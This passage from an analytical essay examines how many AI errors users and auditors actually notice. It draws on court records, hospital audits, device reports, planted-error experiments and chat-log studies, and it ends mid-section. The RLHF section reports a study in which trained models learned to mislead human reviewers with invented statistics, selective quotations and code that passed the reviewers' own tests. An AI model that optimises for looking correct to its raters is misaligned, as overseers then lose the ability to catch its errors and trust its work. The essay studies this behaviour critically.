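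However, the same 50 decisions suggest that this test is weaker than it looks. Forty-seven of them included at least one fabrication. Seventeen included a misrepresentation, but it was never the only kind of error. Sixteen of those 17 also included a fabrication, and the other included false quotations.

The likely reason is that a fake case is what gives the game away. Once a judge finds that one citation does not exist, she checks the others and discovers that a real case has been misdescribed too. A brief that misdescribes three real cases and invents none would probably not set off that search. And if somebody did notice, it would look like ordinary bad lawyering, which courts have seen for centuries, and nobody would have grounds to blame an AI system. If this is right, then models that stop inventing cases will take the misdescribed ones out of the database along with the invented ones,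 even if they are as common in briefs as ever. (It's also possible that AI systems rarely misdescribe cases without inventing some. The database can't rule this out, but it would be a strange coincidence for tools that look up real documents.)

A better test would compare a random sample of briefs filed in early 2025 with another from late 2026, looking up every citation and having lawyers read the cited cases. If Charlotin is right, invented and misdescribed cases should both have become rarer. If the rival reading is right, invented cases should have become rarer while misdescribed ones held steady or increased. Briefs from before 2022 would supply the baseline, because lawyers misdescribed precedents long before they used AI.

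Charlotin runs an automated reference checker called PelAIkan. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of the January cases, a federal court warned a plaintiff without determining whether his brief contained any hallucinations. PelAIkan found at least two, as well as several misrepresentations. This is only one brief, and it was already under suspicion, but it shows that a court can discuss possible errors without confirming them, even in the field where checking is easiest.

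### Hospitals, where auditors read the records themselves

A court register contains no count of the fakes that nobody noticed, but something close to such a count exists for hospitals. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) audits federal health programs. Its reviewers took a nationally representative sample of patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program that mostly serves older people. They identified events in which care had harmed a patient, then asked each hospital for any incident reports it had on those events.

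HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that incident reporting systems had captured 14% of harm events. Every hospital in the review had a reporting system, and administrators said they relied heavily on it to identify problems.

The auditors also asked hospital administrators about the 86% of events that went unreported. The administrators said staff had not perceived 61% of all events as reportable. The other 25% were of a kind that staff commonly report but had not reported this time.

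The 61% and the 25% correspond only loosely to the share of harm events that staff didn't recognize and the share they recognized but didn't report. A nurse may notice that a drug has made a patient sick but not consider it reportable because the drug often does that. Harm is also not the same as error. In a later sample, HHS OIG judged that better care would have prevented only 43% of the harm events. The 14% is therefore not a recognition rate for medical errors, let alone for AI errors. It does show that a profession with legal duties, trained staff and dedicated software can miss six-sevenths of what it is trying to count, and that most of these events are missed before anyone considers whether to file a report.

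AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a federal summary of the audit, notes that hospital staff had not voluntarily reported any of the sample's "never events", mistakes so grave that they should never happen.

### Did hospitals get better at it?

HHS OIG repeated the audit with patients discharged in October 2018. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, July 2025) reports that hospitals missed 49% of these events, compared with 86% in the first audit. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo from the deputy inspector general, compares the two figures and writes that this "suggests improvement". But the office's overview page, *Adverse Events* (HHS OIG, 2025), describes the new results as similar to those of more than a decade ago and says only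 that hospitals may have improved.

The two figures measure different things. The 2012 audit looked for events only in incident reporting systems, while the 2025 audit also counted events in hospitals' other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had flagged 54% of the captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. The first audit's 14% might have been higher if it had counted those systems, so the wider definition could account for part of the improvement, and conceivably all of it.

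The headline figure of half also makes the hospitals' reporting look slightly better than the evidence shows. The hospitals answered for 266 of the 299 harm events in the sample and could show that they had captured 94 (35%). The auditors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. The captured share is therefore between 35% and 51%, and it is about half only if every unclear event was captured. The hospitals were also answering in 2023 about events from 2018.

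The reasons for the misses are more useful than the trend. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the breakdown:

| Why the hospital had not captured the event | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider it harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's disease | 20% |
| Capturing it was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
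| It occurred after discharge | 4% |

(Fierce Healthcare has 18% rather than 16% for standard practice.) The 20% in the second row are the closest hospital equivalent to the school official's wrong standard error. Sick patients do get worse, so nothing looked out of place when the patient did. An outsider who reviews the whole record afterwards can sometimes tell the difference. Maxwell describes a hospital that did not report a case of *C. difficile*, a gut infection, because staff believed the patient already had it when he was admitted. The auditors' physicians determined that it had developed more than three days after admission.

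By contrast, only 8% of the misses were events that staff agreed their systems should have caught. Telling staff to report more diligently would do very little about the other 92%.

Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, and that teaching hospitals missed events more often than other hospitals, perhaps because their care is more complex. Definitions also varied so much that one hospital might have to report an event that another would not. Ranking hospitals by the number of incidents on file would therefore be close to meaningless as a measure of quality, and a hospital that started looking harder for incidents would fall in the ranking.

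### The further away the register, the less it holds

The reporting rate depends on the register. Hospitals' own files contained 94 of the 266 harm events. According to Maxwell's memo, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of those 94 to an outside body, and the hospitals reported five. They also reported seven others voluntarily. Hospitals therefore reported 12 of the 266 events, or under 5%, to anyone outside, excluding confidential reports to patient safety organizations, which the auditors did not count. Two of the events that hospitals should have reported to their state, but didn't, had contributed to a patient's death.

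AI developers, like the outside bodies, may not hear about errors that users recognize. A customer's staff might notice an error, fix it and perhaps mention it to a supervisor without telling the company that built the model. The invented figures in the previous section assumed that users report every error they recognize, which overstates reporting.

A mandatory register may hold only about half of the events it is meant to record, even when nearly all of them are recognized. HHS OIG's overview lists audits of falls that caused major injury and put the patient in hospital. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of these falls, and home health agencies failed to report more than half. Nobody could overlook falls this serious, so failure to recognize them can explain hardly any of the missing reports.

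The hospital audits have a blind spot of their own. The reviewers worked from medical records, so they could only find harm that had left a trace there, and the true capture rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones. This matters more as AI enters the hospital. A record is a good check on a doctor because nurses, laboratories and monitors all contribute to it independently. If a transcription tool writes the note and leaves out a symptom, an auditor who reads the note years later will have the same gap in front of him as the clinician who approved it. (How well physicians catch errors in AI drafts is a matter for experiments.)

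### Medical devices, and errors that are part of the specification

Manufacturers of AI medical devices, such as software that reads scans, must report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could lead to death or serious injury if they happened again. The reports go into a public database.

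Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched this database for reports on roughly 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. Most of the reports came from two of them. It is more likely that those two fail in ways people notice, or that their makers report more diligently, than that they are very unsafe and the more than 900 others are nearly flawless. The reports therefore probably contain almost no information about the safety of the other devices.

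When a report does exist, it may not show whether the AI was at fault. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024, *npj Digital Medicine*) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 did not contain enough information to decide. The AI may therefore have played a part in anywhere from 25% to 60% of the incidents. People use the same form to report a cracked screen and a bad algorithm, and in most cases those who wrote the reports were probably not thinking about whether the AI was at fault.

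Malfunction reports for medical devices suit faults like a cracked screen much better than wrong AI outputs. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose a tool for reading chest scans has a specified accuracy of 90%. It will misread ten scans in a hundred on average, and the regulator knew this when it allowed the tool onto the market. A single wrong reading is therefore within the device's specification. If the error seriously injures a patient, the injury is reportable, but only if someone connects it to the reading. A radiologist who catches the error in time has little reason to report it.

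Now suppose that the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool's accuracy drops to 80%. This malfunction doubles the number of errors, but each wrong reading looks just like the earlier ones. The failure shows only in the error rate, which somebody has to measure by checking a batch of readings and counting the right ones as well as the wrong ones. In a batch of 50, the expected number of errors is five at 90% accuracy and ten at 80%. A tool that was still 90% accurate would make ten or more errors only about 2% of the time, so even this small check would give a fairly clear warning. A thousand incident reports would not give that warning, because they contain no information about the readings that nobody complained about.

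Hospital staff reasoned in the same way about the harm events they did not record, regarding many of them as known complications and side effects expected in normal care. They may be right about each patient, but leaving these events unrecorded can keep the hospital from noticing that a complication has become twice as common.

Deterioration is harder to show in language models than in the chest scanner. Their makers warn users that the output may contain mistakes, but they don't usually promise a particular accuracy for a particular job. Users have been told to expect the mistakes they catch, and without a promised figure such as 90%, nobody has a baseline for showing that the system has got worse.

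### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast cancer screening programs can look for missed cancers without relying on complaints. After a clear mammogram, a woman's next screening is typically two or three years later. A cancer diagnosed in the meantime is called an *interval cancer*, and programs count these by matching their own records against cancer diagnoses. Neither the woman nor her doctor needs to suspect that the radiologist missed something, because the cancer is diagnosed for reasons unrelated to auditing.

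Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, let researchers test AI on errors that nobody noticed at the time. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with support from an AI system that sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the investigators could conclude that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the margin they had set in advance.

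This is much stronger evidence than an absence of complaints would have been. An AI system that overlooked subtle tumors might have pleased everyone at first because it gave quick results and few false alarms, but the interval cancers would have revealed its misses within two years. But the researchers had to follow all of those women for two years to record fewer than 200 interval cancers.

Even this count includes cancers that the reader did not miss, because some interval cancers were absent or not visible at the time of the mammogram and grew quickly afterwards. It also omits some errors, since a slow tumor that the reader missed may cause no symptoms until the next round, when finding it appears to be a success of screening. The comparison between the two groups is still valid because both contain such cases, but 1.55 per 1,000 is not the rate at which the AI-supported readers made mistakes.

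Follow-up of this kind also cannot find unnecessary treatment. Some cancers would never have troubled the patient, and a screen that detects one leads to treatment she didn't need. She can't tell that it was unnecessary, and no interval cancer will appear to reveal the error.

The method needs an outcome that arrives within a reasonable time, is recorded for other reasons, and can be traced to the original output. Many medical predictions meet these conditions, and so do some loan decisions and weather forecasts. The school analysis, a badly argued brief and a misleading summary of the research on a disease do not.

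### Incidents in the news

For AI systems in general, the closest thing to a public register is a collection of news stories. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports of harm, mostly from the press, and the OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news media automatically. The OECD acknowledges that these are likely to be only a subset of the incidents that occur. An error has to pass every filter that the court cases pass, and a journalist also has to find it interesting. A chatbot that insults a customer or a car that hits a pedestrian will easily be included. If a faulty analysis led a school authority to keep paying for a reading program that did nothing, journalists would have little interest even if somebody knew about the error.

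## Experiments that test whether people notice known errors

Registers can't show what share of errors people recognize. The most direct way to measure that share is to give people AI outputs with errors the investigators already know about, and count how many of those errors people find. If 20 people each read a text with five known errors and together find 40 of the possible 100, the recognition rate is 40%. In most of these *planted-error experiments*, the investigators insert the errors themselves. Others use mistakes a model made on its own, on questions with known answers.

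A study in which people only judge AI output can't measure how often they notice errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and a clinician each summarized 70 simulated patient records. Three other clinicians, who had the full record, rated each summary without being told who had written it. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. According to the record, the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

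Shemtob and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of summary were similarly accurate, but the counts of 11 and 12 include only the errors that raters noticed. If the raters caught half of the clinicians' errors and a quarter of GPT-4's, the clinicians' summaries contained 24 errors and GPT-4's contained 44. The study can't rule this out because nobody knew in advance where the errors were.

Judges with more expertise can also miss AI errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers in their own fields, and judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers. A mistaken criticism that convinced the scientist would have counted in GPT-5.2's favor.

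### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patient messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

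Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. Two contained false statements, one a typo in a drug's name and the other out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out what the patient most needed to hear. One did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message describing a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

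Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and still left the error in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that the physician found the error.

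Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a patient a faulty reply. Those physicians would have had little reason to complain to the company that built the tool.

The experiment measured whether the error remained in the final message, which only approximates whether the doctor noticed it. A doctor could have seen the misspelled drug name and left it, thinking the patient would understand. A doctor seems less likely to have noticed the signs of ketoacidosis and left the advice about stomach viruses unchanged, and only five of the 20 flagged that omission.

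The physicians did about equally badly at catching omissions and false statements, though omissions might be expected to be harder to catch because the doctor has to think of the missing point herself. This may be because the patient's message described symptoms that could remind the doctor of the missing diagnosis, whereas outdated vaccination advice looks just like current advice. With 20 physicians and four errors, though, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference.

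The small sample also makes the rates imprecise. Five out of 20 is 25%, but the true rate among similar doctors could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors didn't know them and couldn't harm them. Doctors might do better with a child they have treated for years, and worse with the fortieth message of the day. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If fewer than four in 18 drafts are faulty in ordinary use, doctors may be even less vigilant there.

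### Do people do any better with human work?

Reviewers of human work also missed about two-thirds of the errors long before language models, so the problem isn't limited to AI or to doctors who trust it too much. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent three test papers to 607 peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors inserted.

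Biro's physicians also found about a third of the errors. The match is a coincidence, since finding one error in a short message is very different from finding 14 in a research paper. But it means we can't conclude from Biro's result that AI errors are unusually hard to notice. Showing that would require an experiment in which the same doctors check drafts by colleagues and drafts by a model, with the same errors in both.

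Peer reviewers may also recognize more errors than they write down, since a reviewer who has found one serious enough to reject the paper has little reason to list the other eight. The error they found most often was biased randomization, in which the method of assigning patients to treatments favored one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper named this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

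Schroter and colleagues had also randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and the training made little difference. A later review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, covered ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. An organization's instruction to staff to "check the AI's work carefully" is probably weaker than either kind of training.

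### Large errors, small errors and convincing citations

*EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after the investigators had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, and they caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four.

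This matters for premise 4, the claim that a growing share of the remaining errors lies beyond what users can recognize. If a new model is off by two points where the old one was off by four, the recognition rate would fall from 55% to 29%, even though the experts judge as well as before. Smaller errors usually do less harm, so the new model might still be an improvement. But small errors can still be harmful. The school authority's standard error was off by less than a factor of three, and that was enough to make noise look like a finding.

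The experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If one rating in 20 were wrong, 1,000 ratings would draw 22 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones, so fewer than one in five objections would point a developer to a real error. The experts' revisions of their own ratings would help the developer even less, because the experts revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct output.

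The clearest evidence on expertise comes from a study that used mistakes a model made on its own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches medical sources and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and gave a final answer. With CORA's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

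The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had started with the right answer in 48 of these and kept it in 31 (65%). The physician had also started with a wrong answer in the other 44, and none ended with the right one. Some of these physicians may have rejected CORA's answer for another wrong one, so their recognition rate isn't necessarily zero. But none of them could have told CORA's developers the correct answer.

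So even among specialists, catching an error depended on already knowing the answer to that question. CORA's users were also unusually well placed to catch errors, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's. Most people consult an AI system because they don't have an answer yet.

In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the convincing citations were not assigned at random, and physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have read the sources more generously.

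The physicians also had good reason to pay attention to the citations. When most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. People who trust well-supported answers and doubt the rest will do better on average, but the errors they miss will be in the well-supported answers. A lawyer whose research tool retrieves real cases but misdescribes them is in much the same position.

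### AI systems as checkers

If AI systems catch errors that people miss, the recognition rate could rise without users learning anything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and the systems together caught 93.

That looks far better than the *BMJ* reviewers' three in ten, but the papers and the errors were different. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms, and a system that criticizes everything in a paper will flag most of the planted errors.

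All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A reader can see a false number and doubt it, but has to know what is missing to notice a deletion, as with the article on high cholesterol that never mentioned the inherited form. Biro's doctors at least had the patient's symptoms to prompt them.

Like people, AI checkers tend to have more trouble with subtle errors than with blatant ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 357 errors into papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest found under 5% of even the blatant ones.

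*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives an example of a subtle error in code. In its experiments, Claude reviewed short Python functions, each with one planted bug. It found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, every time. When finding the bug required knowledge of the field the code was written for, Claude's detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated rates between known points by the wrong method. In all five reviews of that function, Claude missed the error, raised an issue about sorting instead, and declared the implementation correct. Each experiment had only five functions, so the percentages mean little, but this example resembles the school analysis, where the code also ran and only the method was wrong.

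Good AI checkers could therefore offset part of the decline that premise 4 predicts. They'll help least where they have the same gaps as the model that wrote the output.

### When the model changes and the reviewers don't

The experiments so far compare errors or checkers at a single point in time, but premise 4 is about what happens as models change. Much of the debate about this premise stems from a 2024 experiment on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters approve of some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce wrong answers of that kind.

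Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such training affects people's ability to recognize errors. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and had people judge the outputs from before and after RLHF. For the reading task they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer. For the programming task they hired ten computer science and electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. The reviewers didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

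The reading experiment had two variants. In one, the reward model learned from people's judgments on this task. In the other, it learned from general preferences that users of a public chatbot site expressed.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
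| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved wrong answers about 60% more often after the training. The comparison covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training. The training barely improved the model's accuracy on either task.

Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but the outputs had changed. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and included invented statistics and selective quotations that reviewers found convincing. The programming model's faulty programs had usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After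 RLHF, some passed all of the reviewer's tests, and the code was harder to read.

If these students had been the only source of error reports, they would have rejected about 70 of every 100 wrong programs from the old model and 52 from the new one. A company that counted rejections would have recorded 26% fewer errors from the new model, even though all of the programs from both models were wrong.

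Premise 4 predicts this kind of decline, but the cause here is different, because these models got better at looking right without getting better at their tasks. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did improve, and when they were wrong they misled the reviewers far less often. On this evidence, whether people recognize errors may depend more on what a developer rewards in training than on how capable the model is.

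The time limit also kept reviewers from checking an argument against the whole passage. They had three minutes, and the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, roughly 3,700 words, which most people need around a quarter of an hour to read. The correct answers in the dataset came from people who had no time limit, so many of the reviewers could presumably have recognized the errors with more time. The experiment didn't vary the limit, so it doesn't show how much more time they would have needed.

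### The dispute over Wen's experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the study's code and argue that the training was too unusual to tell us much about RLHF as developers practice it. The code cut the reading passages so short during training that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it had no way to check whether an answer was correct. As a result, the model could learn only to make its answers sound right.

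They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer got higher reward scores while doing worse at the task. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although the original pattern did not return.

The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the passages were left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper doesn't mention this choice.

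Their case is strong for the reading task but weaker for programming. The training code for programming cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answer length, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They didn't rerun that training, and they didn't repeat the human study for either task.

They also don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, but that it is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF with paid raters causes it. So the measurement of the reviewers is still valid. It shows that people with the same skills, working at least as hard, can recognize far fewer of one model's errors than of another's, although the training that produced the difference was probably not typical.

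Premise 4 therefore still lacks a clean test. The results of *EduPanel* and of Chanda and colleagues fit the premise, but neither study gave the same checkers errors from both a weaker model and a much stronger one.

### Errors that no investigator could plant

Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. If an investigator changes a number in a table but not in the text, an attentive reader will notice the mismatch. Planted errors can also be harder to find, because an investigator who wants an interesting result will avoid errors that everybody would catch. Litvak says he doesn't know how his 100 errors compare with the errors in real papers. Chanda and Wen avoided this problem by using mistakes that models had made, though on exam-style questions and programming puzzles rather than anyone's daily work.

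Participants in these experiments are probably more alert than ordinary users. Wen's programming reviewers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Chanda's physicians had to judge the citations before they could continue, whereas few users open citations unprompted. However, doctors may be more careful at work than in a study, because a mistake could harm a patient or lead to the loss of their license. On balance, the experiments may well overstate how often people recognize errors in everyday use, but no one has shown by how much.

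A better experiment could fix these faults, but it still couldn't include errors that the investigators themselves wouldn't recognize. Investigators can partly get around this by testing people who know less than they do. For example, a statistician could plant the wrong standard error in a hundred printouts and send them to a hundred school officials. That would give a good estimate of how often officials recognize this error, and most people who use AI systems today are in a similar situation to those officials.

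This kind of experiment wouldn't work for a model whose mistakes the investigators can't identify. In Wen's programming task, the investigators didn't have to understand the programs, because each problem came with an average of 34 tests that a computer could run. Few other kinds of work come with such tests. For the rest, someone has to write an answer key, and if the key is wrong, the investigators will count a participant's correct objection to an AI answer as a false alarm.

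## What chat logs and edits show about the errors users notice

Outside experiments, some users complain to the chatbot about a mistake, correct its output themselves or press a button to flag it, even though nobody has asked them to look for mistakes. Researchers can count these reactions without planting any errors, but the counts miss people who notice a mistake and don't react.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analyzed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Users let researchers publish their conversations, without identifying details, in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model from 2026, classified 62,557 of them as containing a failure and sorted those by how the user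 responded.

| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible (the user reacted) | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible (the user did not react) | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed (the user reacted to some failures and missed others) | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof call a failure *invisible* if something went wrong and the user gave no open sign of a problem. They count competent answers to questions the user didn't ask as failures, along with false statements. They write that monitoring that relies on complaints and similar signals would catch just 12% of failures, but it would also catch the mixed conversations, so 21% is a fairer figure.

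### Labels from a model that read only a summary

Potts and Sudhof first read 100 conversations each to identify the main kinds of failure. Some users wanted help with complex code and others switched between languages, and the researchers found that judging a single conversation thoroughly could take extensive research. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label 1,000 conversations, compare their disagreements and refine the guidelines under the researchers' supervision.

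The final procedure had two stages. First, three models (the same two and Claude Sonnet 4.6) tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals. Fifty of these concerned the AI, such as a factual error or a missed request, and 13 concerned the user, such as a correction or an expression of frustration. Then the annotating model used only a short report of these tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

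On a test sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The 94% is an average over four yes-or-no labels (visible, invisible, mixed and no failure), though Potts and Sudhof say that the models disagreed on only 6% of cases. If one model labels a conversation invisible and the other labels it no failure, they still agree on two of the four labels. The figures for the separate labels imply that the models classified about 12% of conversations differently. When they read the conversations directly, without the report of tags, they differed on about 29%.

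Raters who read the same summary will agree more often than raters who read the full record, but their agreement can't show that the summary was accurate. The models agreed less well on the tags themselves, with a kappa of 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the AI and only 0.49 for whether the AI had made a factual error. We should therefore trust the labels more on whether a user corrected the AI than on whether the AI was wrong.

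No independent human experts labeled a set of conversations for comparison, so nobody knows how often the models were wrong about the same conversation. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus 4.6 can reliably detect the failures of such weaker models. That seems reasonable when the failure is an invented book title, but less convincing when Opus has to guess what an anonymous person wanted from a one-line request.

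### Conversations with nobody left to react

In 63% of the 100,000 conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log ended with ChatGPT's answer and could not show the user's reaction. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

They say that single-message conversations do not account for most of the invisible failures, but their own percentages suggest otherwise. Nearly every failure in such a conversation has to count as invisible. If all of them do, then a share of 79% overall and 50% in the longer conversations means that about three-quarters of the invisible failures came from single-message conversations. (In a smaller sample of single-message conversations, the models found a failure in 41.7%. That rate would make the proportion just over half.)

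In the most common pattern among the failures, which Potts and Sudhof call *the walkaway*, the user stops writing before the problem is solved. Some of these users probably noticed the failure. A person who asks for books on a subject and finds that ChatGPT has invented one may search a library catalog instead. Others may have got enough of what they wanted, or been interrupted. The instructions to the annotating model defined an invisible failure as one that the user did not catch or did not react to, so the label covers both these people and those who believed a false answer.

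*The confidence trap*, in which the AI confidently states something false and the user accepts it, comes closer to describing errors that users don't recognize. But in a single-message conversation, the log doesn't show whether the user accepted the statement, so the annotating model's label rests on an assumption that they did.

The logs therefore give only a minimum for how often users recognize errors. If the labels are right, users noticed at least one failure in 21% of the failed conversations, and in about half of the longer ones. The true shares could be much higher. Planted-error experiments provide better evidence because researchers can ask participants for their judgment, although these experiments involve far fewer people.

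### If newer models fail less often

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations in their test sample. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, compared with under 10% for the newer models.

This supports a serious objection to worrying about the undercount: if AI systems make far fewer errors, it matters less that users miss most of them. At these rates, 10,000 such requests would have produced 4,170 failures from the old models and fewer than 1,000 from a new one. Even if users had noticed 21% of the old failures and would notice none of the new ones, unnoticed failures would fall from about 3,300 to under 1,000. For someone who wants to know how likely an answer is to mislead her, this fall matters much more than the recognition rate.

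The real improvement may be smaller, because three of the four new models also tagged the answers, and Opus 4.6 made the final decisions. Potts and Sudhof trusted the original labels because the annotating model was far stronger than the models it judged. Here, Opus 4.6 was judging itself and models about as strong, so it may have missed the same errors they did. This could explain some of the fourfold drop, but probably not most of it.

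The requests also came from people using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. If people give better models harder work, the failure rate in real use will have fallen by less. Use has also grown. Potts and Sudhof cite figures of 451 million ChatGPT messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later. This nearly sixfold growth would outweigh a fourfold fall in the failure rate, so the total number of failures could have risen. Even with a low failure rate, a great many errors could go unnoticed.

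Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures are still invisible, and they take this as evidence that the problem persists in newer models. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because no user received the new answers. Nobody could complain about them, so even an obvious error by GPT-5.4, such as placing Paris in Spain, would have counted as invisible.

The tags are a little more informative. Between the original answers and Sonnet 4.6's, cases where the answer drifted off topic fell from 74 to 0, and cases where it left the conversation stalled fell from 167 to 8. But cases where the AI silently made an assumption about the request fell only from 316 to 199. This is roughly what premise 4 predicts, since a user can see at once that an answer is off topic but may never learn of an unstated assumption. However, the annotators hardly agreed on what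 counted as a silent assumption (kappa = 0.20).

### Which users talk back

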